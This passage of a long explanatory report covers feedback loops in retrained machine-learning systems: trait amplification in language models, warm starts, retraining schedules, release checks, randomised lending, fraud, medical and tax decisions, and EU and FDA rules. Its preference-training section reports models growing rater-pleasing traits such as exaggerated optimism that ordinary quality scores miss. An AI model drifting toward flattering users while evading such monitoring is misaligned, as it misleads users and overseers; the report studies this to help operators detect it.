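Roe and colleagues again found no significant growth in a smaller test of document training with carried-over weights, so the lack of amplification was not due to restarting. In the repeated hopelessness runs that reused the first model, the trait grew in 20 of 30 runs with restarts and 16 of 30 without. Restarting may therefore not stop amplification when supervised training does cause it.

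#### Learning from preferences

Preference training gave a different result. The model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Roe and colleagues used a method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises the average of

−log σ(b × [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The probability of an answer is p under the current model and p₀ under the model at the start of the cycle. The constant b controls how closely training keeps the model to that starting point.

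The preferred answers came from the latest version and the rejected ones from the initial model. Roe and colleagues were assuming, not observing, that users always like the newest version better. When each retraining started from the last version's weights, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The low opinion of human nature grew moderately, and a tendency to give harmful advice barely changed.

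Carrying over weights allows this growth because each cycle starts where the last one ended. Suppose one cycle can raise a trait by at most five points. Ten successive cycles could then raise it by 50 points, even though training keeps each version close to the last. If every cycle restarts from the initial model, none can end more than five points above it. Imitation doesn't keep pushing the trait higher, because a model that already matches its examples has nothing more to learn from them.

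When Roe and colleagues restarted the model each cycle, the traits mostly stopped growing. The exception was when they used a constant learning rate and enlarged the dataset to 600 pairs per cycle. The trait score then rose, but stopped rising after the second cycle. Their conclusion that restarting "eliminates" amplification is therefore slightly too strong.

| Training | Restart each cycle | Weights carried over |
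|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | Growth rare and hard to repeat | Similar to restarts for hopelessness, the trait compared |
| Documents | Growth in 12 of 270 runs | No significant growth in a smaller test |
| Preferences | Mostly no growth, with one exception | Growth across many settings |

Roe and colleagues infer that amplification is most likely to come from continual post-training, the repeated rounds of training that follow a model's initial training. They suggest limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. The evidence supports this as a precaution, but the preference experiments used a model with 4 billion parameters and mostly 40–160 pairs per cycle. Commercial systems learn from longer conversations and more varied data.

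An operator who looks only at ordinary quality scores might not notice the growth. In supervised training, amplified traits often made the answers incoherent, and one model eventually produced almost nothing but emojis. But in preference training, coherence ratings usually stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues recommend monitoring traits that are undesirable but likely to please human raters, such as exaggerated positivity.

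### Learning problems in old weights

Warm starts can cause problems even when no feedback loop exists. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained image classifiers on part of a dataset and then continued training on all of it. These classifiers fitted the training images about as well as classifiers trained on the whole dataset from random weights, but made more mistakes on new images.

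In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained with standard methods on long sequences of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones, until they learned no better than shallow networks. A system with this problem may fail to correct a mistake even after randomisation has supplied the right data, and an operator could wrongly blame the data. Training a fresh model on the same records would show whether the data or the old network was at fault.

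#### Partial resets

Both papers propose ways to keep some of the old learning. Ash and Adams shrink the old weights and add noise before training:

new starting weights = k × old weights + small random noise

where k is between 0 and 1. A value of 1 without noise is an ordinary warm start, while 0 discards the old weights. Dohare and colleagues instead keep resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units during training.

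Shrinking could also weaken a mistake that a feedback loop has stored in the weights. Suppose the app's operator has deleted the old astronomy records, and the model's default score for unfamiliar topics is 40%. If each reset moves the astronomy score halfway to the default, the score rises from 20% to 30% and then to 35%, and the app will play astronomy again after the second reset. Shrinking a real network's weights doesn't change its predictions so regularly, and if the old records remain, training will pull the score back towards 20%.

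Resetting little-used units carries a different risk in a feedback loop, because some of them may help the model recognise content that is rare only because the system stopped showing it. A reset may usefully remove a mistaken low score for that content, but it may also remove the model's ability to recognise it. An operator who uses partial resets should therefore compare the model before and after on rare cases from outside data.

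A compromise that takes less compute than always restarting is to use warm starts for most updates and retrain from scratch at longer intervals. An operator who updates daily and restarts monthly never carries weights through more than about 30 updates. The right interval depends on the system. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, carrying weights over made little difference for six generations, but one of those generations is not equivalent to a day of recommender training.

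### Choosing when to retrain

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists five common reasons to retrain: a fixed schedule, falling performance, an alarm for changing data, a change in the systems that supply the data, and a person's decision.

A fixed schedule is easy to plan, but the operator may spend money on retraining when nothing has changed. Retraining only when an alarm goes off can avoid this, but an alarm based on ordinary accuracy misses lock-in, so the operator should also run it on random or outside data.

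#### The data window

The operator also has to choose how far back the training data goes. Afdideh and colleagues describe a range from training on the full history to learning from each new record as it arrives. The full history helps a model retain what it has learned, whereas a short window lets it adapt faster.

Random records may need to be kept longer than ordinary ones. In the earlier example with 1,000 options, estimating each success rate to within half a percentage point took 73 days of random data. If the operator deletes everything older than 30 days, the margin of error never falls below about 0.8 points.

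If tastes are stable enough, the operator can keep random records for 73 days and ordinary ones for 30. Random records will then make up a larger share of the training data than of the traffic, and the operator must adjust the weights to account for this. If tastes change too fast, the operator can collect more random data each day or accept a less precise estimate.

#### Comparing the cost with the benefit

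Retraining costs include computing, staff time, data cleaning and the risk of releasing a worse model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, compare these with the cost of the model's mistakes. In their simplest version, the total cost is

C = eN × (aR + sum of the error rates in each period)

where N is the number of predictions per period, e the cost of one mistake, and R the number of retrainings. If one retraining costs c, then a = c/(eN).

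Suppose a fraud detector checks 100,000 payments a week, each mistake costs £10, and retraining costs £20,000. Getting every payment wrong would cost £1 million a week, so a is £20,000 divided by £1 million, or 0.02. If retraining lowers the error rate by half a percentage point, it saves £5,000 a week and pays for itself in four weeks.

Future error rates are unknown, so Regol and colleagues forecast them. Their method has four steps:

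1. Test several past models on the datasets that arrived after each was trained.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts error from the training date, the test date, the gap between them and how much the data have changed.
3. Use the regression to forecast the range of likely costs if the operator retrains now or keeps the current model, including the costs of later decisions.
4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the total cost is lower with retraining than without it.

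Using the 95th percentile instead of the median makes the decision more cautious when forecasts are uncertain. The operator repeats the calculation as new results arrive. The method works whether the operator retrains from the last version or from scratch, because it needs only each model's cost and performance.

Regol and colleagues tested it on five real datasets and two artificial ones. It had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven, sometimes by a tiny margin. On the seventh, flight delays, an earlier cost-based method did slightly better. The table gives average results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall. The cost of retraining is low when a is 0.1 and high when a is 0.9, and costs are in units of eN.

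| Method | Retrainings if cheap | Total cost | Retrainings if expensive | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Alarm for changing data | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The fixed interval and the alarm each led to the same number of retrainings at both prices. Forecasting led to more retrainings when retraining was cheap, but still fewer than half as many as an operator with perfect foresight would have chosen.

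Regol and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of worthwhile retrainings over T periods:

R ≤ T − √(a/L)

where L is the most that the error rate on any dataset can differ between models trained one period apart. If the limit is below 1, retraining can't pay for itself. With eight periods, a = 0.5 and L = 0.01, the limit is about 0.9, so the operator should keep the existing model. For the fraud detector over 52 weeks, with L at half a percentage point, the limit is 50 retrainings, which rules out almost nothing.

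This method assumes that future data will be the same whichever model is live, and it was not designed for feedback loops. In a system that shapes its own data, a new model can change later outcomes, and the error rate on ordinary records leaves out options the system never tries. Measuring errors on random or outside data would address that omission, but not the new model's effect on later outcomes. The forecast can help control costs but can't replace a test for feedback.

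### How frequent retraining affects a loop

If each retraining strengthens a feedback loop, retraining more often strengthens it faster. In Hardt's watch-time model with a feedback strength of 1.2 and no penalty on large predictions, every retraining increases the error by 20%. Over four weeks, weekly retraining roughly doubles the error, while daily retraining multiplies it by about 165.

Frequent retraining also speeds up recovery when the loop corrects itself. With a feedback strength of 0.9, four weekly retrainings leave 66% of the error, while 28 daily ones leave 5%. Both calculations assume that people respond fully to each version before the next one is trained. If they take a week to respond, daily retraining will have less effect than calculated.

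Retraining too soon can also cause lock-in by giving an unlucky start more influence. Suppose the video app plays a new topic ten times an hour until the next retraining, then drops it if its observed finish rate is below cooking's 30%. If the topic's true finish rate is 50%, the chance of dropping it is 5.5% when the app retrains after an hour (10 plays) and less than one in a million when it retrains after a day (240 plays).

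Waiting a day to retrain also means the app spends that day playing topics that really are bad. The operator can instead retrain hourly but require a minimum number of plays before dropping a topic. This keeps the rest of the model current while the app collects enough evidence about new topics.

For generative models, retraining more often can reduce the share of new human-written data in each round. Suppose people write 1,000 suitable documents a day, and each version trains on 10,000 documents, with generated text making up the rest. Weekly retraining can use 7,000 new human documents, or 70% of the total. If daily retraining uses only that day's human documents, the share is 10%.

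In Hardt's formula for inherited error, 30% of the error remains after one weekly round and 48% after seven daily rounds. Daily retraining also creates new sampling errors seven times as often. Keeping the last seven days of human documents in each daily mix would raise the fresh share back to 70%.

### Checking and releasing a new version

A release check should compare the new model with both the live model and a fixed earlier version. Comparing only with the live model can let small losses build up. If each release is 0.5% worse than the last and the check allows a loss of that size, performance will be almost 10% lower after 20 releases.

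The following procedure uses the random and outside data from earlier in the loop:

1. Save a fixed version. Keep its weights, its software and the instructions for preparing its inputs. Choose a version that performed well on outside data, and check regularly that it still runs.
2. Hold back test data. Set aside some random and outside records before training, and keep them out of the training data for every candidate.
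3. Train two candidates on the same data. Start one from the live weights and the other from the fixed original weights. If this is too expensive every time, train the second at longer intervals.
4. Test the candidates, the live model and the fixed version. Compare their errors for each important group and type of content, as well as their variety and any traits that might grow.
5. Release the best candidate to a small random group of users. Compare their outcomes with those of users who still have the live model, for long enough to include delayed effects.
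6. Expand the release in stages. Decide in advance which results will stop it, so that nobody has to invent a limit after seeing bad news.

Records of randomly chosen options are more useful for testing a model's predictions than for testing its choices, because every record can test a prediction but few match the option the model would have chosen. Even an accurate model may therefore need a live test to show that its choices are better.

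The fixed version will become outdated, so a new model may beat it only because its training data is more recent. But a new model that does worse than the fixed version on current outside data needs investigation before release. The operator should also keep a more recent version that passed the same checks, to use as an emergency replacement.

In regulated fields, operators may have to agree on changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has a framework for specifying future changes to a model in a predetermined change control plan. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found that the technical details needed to evaluate such changes were persistently omitted.

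Rolling back the weights does not remove the data collected while the faulty version was live. If that version changed people's behaviour or promoted the wrong options, the next model can learn the same fault from the records from that period. The operator should label every record with the model version that produced it, and exclude or reweight the affected records before retraining.

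## Randomising decisions about people in lending, medicine and tax audits

A random choice in a video app may waste a few minutes of someone's time, but one in lending, medicine or tax collection can leave a person with a debt, a preventable illness or an undeserved audit. Operators in these fields therefore need a good reason for each random decision and a limit on the harm it can do.

What to randomise depends on which outcomes are missing from the data. A lender sees whether accepted applicants repay, so it never has to refuse a good applicant at random. It does have to accept some applicants it would otherwise refuse, to learn whether they repay. A hospital whose doctors act on a risk score has to withhold the score from them for some patients to learn what happens without it. A tax authority has to audit some people it has no reason to suspect.

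| Setting | Missing outcomes | Random element | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Repayment by refused applicants | Accept some of them | The lender, and borrowers who can't repay |
| Payment fraud | Whether blocked payments were honest | Let some through | Usually the seller |
| Medicine | Illness without the score's influence | Withhold the score from some patients | Those patients |
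| Tax | Errors in returns nobody audits | Audit some returns at random | The people audited, and the public through lost revenue |

### Lending to people the model would refuse

Lenders rarely publish results from random approvals. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, which made small loans to customers in Spain. Monedo accepted 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047 in the usual way, and approved another 1,967 at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes a dataset with the same three totals and reports that the lender granted the random loans without scoring the applicants.

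Among the customers Monedo accepted in the usual way, 39% fell at least three months behind with repayments, compared with 66% in the random sample. That sample includes people Monedo would have accepted anyway, so the rate among those it would have refused must be higher than 66%. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's past acceptance rate at 20–40%. If it was 30%, about 78% of the people Monedo would have refused defaulted, and the model was wrong about the other 22%, who repaid. Ordinary records would never have shown these errors.

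#### Tests that leave out refused applicants

The random loans also showed how misleading the usual tests were. Kozodoi and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a defaulter as riskier than a person who repays, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On the random sample, the standard model scored 0.80. Estimates based only on accepted applicants missed the true score by about 0.12. Weighting the accepted applicants to resemble the whole population did not help, because some kinds of applicant hardly appeared among them.

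Kozodoi and colleagues propose simulating the missing outcomes for refused applicants. They take each applicant's default probability from an earlier model, draw a random outcome with that probability, and calculate the new model's score as if the outcome were real. They repeat this many times and average the results. The typical error fell to 0.011, and they estimate that a lender who used the method to choose its acceptance rate would make about 8% more profit.

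This method needs no random loans, but its guesses about refused applicants come from a model that may share the original mistake. In simulations, it still did better than ignoring those applicants, even when its guesses were poor. However, a lender can find out how poor the guesses are only by accepting some of the people it would otherwise refuse.

Guessing the outcomes of refused applicants helped training less. When Kozodoi and colleagues added carefully chosen refused applicants with guessed outcomes to the training data, the default rate among the people the model would accept fell from 23.9% to 22.1%. When they assumed that every refused applicant would have defaulted, as a lender does if it treats its own refusals as proof of bad credit, the rate rose to 31.4%.

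They also simulated a lender that retrained its model after each of 500 batches of applications. The model improved as the data grew, but it remained worse than one that also had the outcomes of refused applications. On average, the people it accepted defaulted about 6 percentage points more often. Tests on accepted applicants did not reveal this, since they predicted a default rate of 1.4% when the true rate was 21%.

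#### The cost of random loans

If a lender lends an amount A at interest rate i, the default probability is d and the lender loses a share g of what a defaulter owes, the expected profit on a loan is

A × [(1 + i)(1 − dg) − 1]

Kozodoi and colleagues use US averages of $375 for the loan amount A and 17.33% for the interest rate i. If the lender recovers half of what defaulters owe, loans granted at random, with a 66% default rate, lose about $80 each on average, or $158,000 for 1,967 loans. If it recovers nothing, the total loss is $443,000. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Monedo's accounts.

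With 1,967 loans, the margin of error on the default rate is about 2 percentage points. A quarter as many loans would cost about $39,000 at the lower price and give a margin of 4 points, enough to distinguish 39% from 66%. A lender that wants to know which kinds of applicant it wrongly refuses needs the larger sample, because it has to divide the loans into groups.

### Letting suspicious payments through

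Fraud filters have the same gap in their data, but each mistake is smaller and the operator makes far more decisions. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018) describes how Stripe, an online payments company, handled this gap. Its filter gave each payment a score up to 100 and blocked those above 50. A year later, Stripe trained a new model in the same way, and it performed much worse. The old model had blocked the most obvious fraud, so the new one had few examples of it to learn from.

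The simplest remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments the filter would have blocked. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above 50 and would be blocked, but the system lets 5,000 of them through. Of these, 4,000 are fraudulent and 1,000 honest. The filter is therefore correct on 80% of the payments it would block, and the other 20% are 20,000 payments from honest customers.

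Suppose the average payment is $50. The 4,000 frauds then cost $200,000, usually borne by the seller, which has to return the money after sending the goods. The 1,000 honest payments bring in $50,000 of sales that the filter would have prevented. The company can then estimate the filter's accuracy to within about 1 percentage point. Letting through 0.5% instead of 5% would cost $20,000 and give a margin of 3.5 points, which is enough for a company that only wants to know whether the filter is roughly right.

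Manapat's preferred design lets through many payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores. In his example, a payment that scores 55 has a 30% chance and one that scores 65 a 20% chance, while near 100 the chance may be one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Most of the money is then spent on doubtful cases, but even the filter's most confident decisions can be checked. The drawback is that the estimates are unstable. When Stripe tracked its accuracy over 90 days, a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could noticeably shift the result as it entered or left the period.

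#### Repeated attempts

Fraudsters often try a card several times in a row. Manapat points out that these attempts are not independent, which invalidates the usual margins of error, and recommends making one random decision for the whole checkout session. This is also more secure. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. One decision per session keeps the chance at 5%, provided the fraudster can't start a new session.

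### Medical scores that hide the danger they prevent

A medical risk score usually exists so that doctors can act on it. If they prevent the illness it predicted, the next version is trained on records that make those patients look as if they had been at low risk.

Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk of a serious complication without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat only patients who score above 20%. The original model correctly gives this group a score of 30%, so doctors treat them all, and 10% have the complication. A new version trained on these records gives them 10%, so they go untreated, and 30% have the complication. The next version, trained on the records from that period, gives them 30% again. The complication rate alternates between 10% and 30% for as long as the hospital keeps retraining.

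Doctors may respond more gradually, for example by treating every patient in the group when the score is 30% and proportionally fewer when it is lower.

| Version | Score | Share treated | Complication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 33% | 23% |
| 3 | 23% | 78% | 14% |
| 4 | 14% | 48% | 20% |
| Long run | 18% | 60% | 18% |

The score ends up accurate, since it predicts 18% and 18% of patients have the complication. But doctors now leave 40% of the group untreated, and there are 80 more complications per 1,000 patients than under the first version.

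Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, prove that this is general. If higher scores always lead to more treatment and more treatment always lowers risk, only one score for a given kind of patient remains accurate once doctors act on it. Repeated retraining either settles on that score or ends up alternating between two values, depending on how strongly doctors respond. Liley and colleagues consider both outcomes undesirable. A score that reflects risk after the treatment it prompts generally does not direct limited treatment to the patients who need it most.

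They also show that a better training method can make matters worse, because it fits the distorted records more closely. Managers who see the new version perform badly may reject a method that would have improved results had the data been undistorted.

#### Three ways out

Liley and colleagues discuss three remedies. An analyst can model the treatment as well as the illness, but this requires detailed records of what doctors did and why, and often repeated measurements of each patient. The hospital can fix in advance which treatment follows from which score, so that the analyst knows how the score affected treatment. That takes discretion away from doctors and may bring the system under medical-device rules. Or the hospital can keep a holdout group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score.

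A fourth option, which they suggest in a section of the paper that was not peer reviewed, is to keep the old scores and use each new one alongside them. In the example, doctors would keep treating patients because the first score is 30%, and would read the second score of 10% as the risk that remains after treatment. This avoids withdrawing a treatment because it worked. But the number of scores and treatments keeps growing, and in some of the simulations the results became chaotic.

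#### How large a holdout should be

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) turns the holdout into a practical design. Held-out patients receive ordinary care without the score, and the next version of the model trains only on their data. The hospital holds patients out towards the end of each period between updates, so that the data are recent. Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace the held-out group, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

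A larger holdout gives a more accurate new score but leaves more patients without one. If N is the total number of patients, n the number held out, k₁ the average harm to a patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average harm when doctors use a score trained on n patients, the total harm is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

The best n minimises this total. The example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. The score is updated every five years in a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year, so each period covers 400,000 pregnancies. The best holdout is 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval from about 8,100 to 12,400. A second method that makes fewer assumptions gives 13,313, with almost the same total number of cases.

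Their other figures give an estimate of the harm to patients. They expect 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years, and give the rate under ordinary care as 2.2% in one part of the paper and 2.35% in another. This implies that going without the score causes between 17 and 32 extra cases among the 10,271 women. Compared with ordinary care for everyone, using the score prevents roughly 600 to 1,200 cases. That comparison makes the holdout look somewhat better than it should, because a hospital without one would probably keep using an outdated score, which may still be better than none.

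The exact holdout size is not reliable enough to copy. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves, and they say aspirin reduces the risk to 63% of its original level, although their formula uses 37%. Their general advice is more dependable. Holding out slightly too many patients is safer than holding out too few, because the harm from an inaccurate score can rise steeply as the holdout shrinks. Under common assumptions, the best size also grows only with the square root of the population, so a health service with four times as many patients needs a holdout only twice as large.

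They also simulated three policies over time. Harm rose gradually when the hospital never updated the score and sharply when it retrained on all patients. With a holdout, harm stayed low apart from a brief increase each time the hospital held patients out. Neither this work nor that of Liley and colleagues tested the policies on real patients.

In a real hospital, doctors may learn how the score behaves and apply what they learn to patients without one. The holdout would then no longer show what happens without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest having some doctors see only held-out patients, where this is ethically acceptable. Like randomising by user, this requires a larger sample.

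### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects most returns for audit because it expects to find unpaid tax. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the share of individual returns the IRS audited fell from 1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016, and that the algorithmic part of its selection has historically used a model that predicts misreporting. A model trained only on these targeted audits would have the same problem as the lender's, because it would get no data on errors in the returns it rated low-risk.

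The IRS also runs the National Research Program, which audits randomly selected returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports that the program covers about 15,000 returns a year, and that the number is falling and under pressure to fall further. The IRS stratifies the sample by dividing taxpayers into groups and drawing at random from each. With 15,000 audits, it can estimate a national rate of misreporting to within about 1 percentage point, but if it splits them evenly among 100 groups, the margin of error for each group is about 8 points.

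#### Undetected errors

A random audit reveals only the errors that the examiner finds. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Tax Gap* that the IRS adjusts the results of its research audits for errors that examiners missed. For 2014 to 2016, this statistical adjustment raised the estimate of individuals' unreported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so it accounts for almost half of the total. GAO criticises the IRS for not having analysed why examiners miss so much. Random selection removes the bias in who gets audited, but if examiners are worse at finding hidden business income than mistaken tax credits, a model trained on their findings will still select the wrong returns to audit.

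#### Combining random and targeted audits

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* treats audit selection as a way both to collect unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax all taxpayers fail to pay. It uses the research audits as a test population. Since the outcome of every audit is known, researchers can replay different selection methods and see what each would have found.

As a simplified example, suppose a tax authority receives a million returns and can audit 5,000. A model flags 10,000 returns, which average $5,000 each in unpaid tax, while the rest average $200. Auditing only flagged returns brings in $25 million. Auditing 4,000 flagged returns and 1,000 chosen at random from the rest brings in $20.2 million, so the random audits cost $4.8 million in revenue.

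In return, the authority learns that unflagged returns account for $198 million, or 80%, of all the unpaid tax. Suppose half of that comes from a group that makes up 1% of the unflagged returns, each underpaid by $10,000. The random audits would include about ten returns from this group, which may be enough for the authority to notice the pattern. Moving the 4,000 targeted audits to this group would bring in another $20 million a year.

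#### Using a model to choose the research sample

The IRS has also been testing AI to choose the research sample itself. FedScoop reports that the pilot began in the 2019 filing season and that GAO found the documentation of the selection models incomplete. A model can make the sample more efficient by choosing more returns from groups where errors vary widely. This does no harm if every return keeps a known chance of selection, so the programme needs good records of how the model chose.

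Cuts to the IRS also reduce what it can learn. The Washington Times (2026), describing a later GAO audit, reports that fewer audits mean less data for training the agency's AI models. An agency facing such cuts may be tempted to drop random audits first because they bring in the least money, but it needs them to check whether the remaining audits target the right people.

### The dispute over consent and fairness

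Critics of these programmes first point to the people they disadvantage, since most of the benefit goes to others and arrives later. A patient in a holdout goes without a score that the hospital believes would help, and may not have agreed to this. A borrower may not know that the lender's own model predicts a default. A careful taxpayer loses days to a random audit, and *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* cites the objection that such audits burden people who comply while ignoring areas of known noncompliance.

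Defenders reply that the ordinary system also imposes burdens without consent, and tends to impose them on the same people each time. A refused applicant who would have repaid can't prove it, and the lender's next model will probably refuse them again. Old rules can also go unchecked for decades. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* describes a GAO finding that some risk scores in the IRS's main system for choosing returns to audit had not changed since 2001 and some differed by sex. A lottery at least gives everyone in the same position the same chance of bearing the burden.

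Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that in many circumstances it is unethical not to use a holdout. Without one, they say, errors in the score affect the whole population, whereas a holdout confines most of the harm to a small group. This argument is about total harm, so it will not persuade someone who believes that a doctor owes each patient the best care available, whatever future patients might gain. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a holdout cannot be used where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable. They consider it easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often good enough and the harm is small.

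The case for a holdout depends on how sure people are that the model helps. When a hospital first introduces a score, nobody may know whether it improves care, so held-out patients lose nothing of proven value. The case is also fairly strong when a score is so old that doctors have begun to doubt it. It is weakest when recent trials have shown a large benefit, and a hospital should then carefully consider the other remedies before withholding the score.

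#### Why consent can spoil the sample

Asking people's permission settles the dispute better in some settings than in others. Suppose 20% of taxpayers underreport their income and the tax authority audits only volunteers. If 60% of honest taxpayers and 20% of the others agreed to an audit, only 7.7% of the volunteers would have underreported, and the authority would conclude that the problem was less than half its real size.

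Patients have less reason to hide their risk, so a hospital can often ask for their consent. It should compare those who agree with those who refuse, because if mostly healthier patients agree, the holdout will again make the illness look too rare. When asking each patient isn't practical, the hospital can tell all patients that it runs a holdout and let them opt out.

Randomising loan approvals is easier to justify because the applicant has asked for the loan. But the lender may give money to people it expects to struggle, and then pursue them for it. It could limit this harm by cancelling the remaining debt of borrowers who were approved at random and then default. If it announced this beforehand, fewer people would repay, so it would have to cancel the debt only after recording the default. Lending smaller amounts also limits the harm, but people may repay a small loan when they would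 have defaulted on a normal one.

### Limiting the harm

#### Excluding the most dangerous cases

Randomising only near the threshold protects people for whom the decision matters most. One South African lender had its loan officers approve a random selection of the applicants they had narrowly rejected. As with the spam filter, this design can't reveal confident mistakes, such as giving very low scores to a whole group of reliable borrowers.

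A hospital could partly avoid this problem by excluding patients with a risk above, say, 40% from the holdout and treating them all under a fixed rule that retraining can't change. The retrained model would underestimate these patients' risk because it would have no records of them going untreated, but this would do no harm as long as doctors followed the rule and ignored the new score for them. The analyst would also have to use the original score to decide who belongs in this group, or patients would drop out of it as their new scores fell.

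Some organisations can use variation they already have instead of randomising decisions. If a lender assigns applications to its staff more or less at random, and some staff approve more than others, similar applicants get different decisions by chance. The lender can compare these applicants to learn how marginal applicants would perform, at no extra risk, but it learns nothing about applicants whom all staff would refuse.

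#### Caps on loss

Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 a month in deliberate fraud losses. If each payment is $50 and 80% are fraudulent, the team can let through 250 payments a month. After one month, it can estimate the filter's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points, so even a modest budget is useful.

The cap should apply to the money at risk, not the losses so far, because Stripe allowed 60 days for cardholders to dispute payments. A company that waited for $10,000 in confirmed losses could let through two more months of fraud before it noticed. In this example, a limit of $12,500 on the total value let through gives an expected loss of $10,000. The company should also spread the budget over the month. If the budget runs out on the 20th, payments in the last ten days have no chance of getting through, and the company won't see any fraud typical of those days.

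A monetary budget of this kind cannot cap harm to patients. The nearest equivalents are limits on the size of the holdout and on how long any one person can remain in it. A tax authority can similarly exempt people from random audits for some years after they have had one, as long as it accounts for the exemption when calculating each person's chance of selection.

#### Review boards and stopping rules

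The people who run the model gain from the data and bear little of the harm, so someone else should approve the design. A useful review board includes people who could end up in the random group, such as patients or borrowers. It needs to know the expected number of people harmed as well as the percentage randomised. A board told only that 2.6% of patients will be held out may think the risk is minor, when it is deciding whether to accept an expected 17 to 32 extra cases of pre-eclampsia.

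The board should also set a stopping rule before the programme begins. In an ordinary trial, researchers stop if one group does clearly worse. A holdout for a useful score is expected to do slightly worse, so the rule has to specify how much worse is too much. Among 10,271 women with a 2.35% risk, the expected number of cases is 241, and the actual count could easily differ by 30 in either direction by chance. Stopping as soon as there were 20 extra cases would therefore end many holdouts because of chance alone. The count would rarely reach a limit of about 290 by chance, but that limit would still catch a serious problem.

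Checking the results more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the board checks the data five times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the overall chance is about 14%, so each check needs a stricter threshold. The board should also be able to stop the experiment for reasons outside the data, for example if a new treatment makes going without the score more harmful.

### What the law requires

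Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The article doesn't specify randomisation, holdouts or any other remedy, so a developer has to show that its chosen method works. It is also somewhat unclear whether the article applies to a lender that trains a new version offline every month, because each version stays fixed while it is in use.

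These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a payment filter like Stripe's would not fall under it.

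Lenders and device makers should start collecting evidence before those dates. A lender that approves a loan at random in December 2027 may not learn for a year or more whether the borrower repays, and one that has recorded no random approvals by then will have little evidence about the people it refuses.

US rules on medical devices concentrate on how a model may change. A manufacturer describes future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA finalizes guidance on predetermined change control plans* (2024) explains. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance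 recommends that a plan cover the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*.

Liley and colleagues criticised an earlier FDA proposal of this kind as potentially seriously flawed, because it would allow routine updates without dealing with the effects of treatment. Their concern still applies to current plans. Suppose a manufacturer promises to retrain its score every year on the latest patient records and release the new version only if it predicts those records better. The score that settled at 18% would pass this test every year while doctors left 40% of the patients untreated. The plan should state which patients the training and test records come from, whether the score influenced their treatment, and how the manufacturer will estimate their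 risk without that treatment.

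## Applying the remedies to language models that learn from their users

Developers train new versions of a chatbot on its users' reactions, so those users help decide what counts as a good answer, whereas a lender's applicants have no say in what counts as a good loan for its next model. If the chatbot has changed what its users like or believe, it has also changed the standard by which the developer judges the next version.

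This feedback loop has a fast route and a slow one. On the fast route, users rate an answer, correct it or simply keep chatting, and the developer turns these reactions into a reward for the next version. This can take as little as a few hours. On the slow route, users adopt an opinion from the chatbot and repeat it in later conversations and in public writing, which developers collect as training data. This may take years, and the developer that trains on the writing may not be the one whose chatbot influenced it.

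### A mathematical model of shared false beliefs

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and persistent among people, whereas elsewhere in this field the term describes a system that retraining does not improve.

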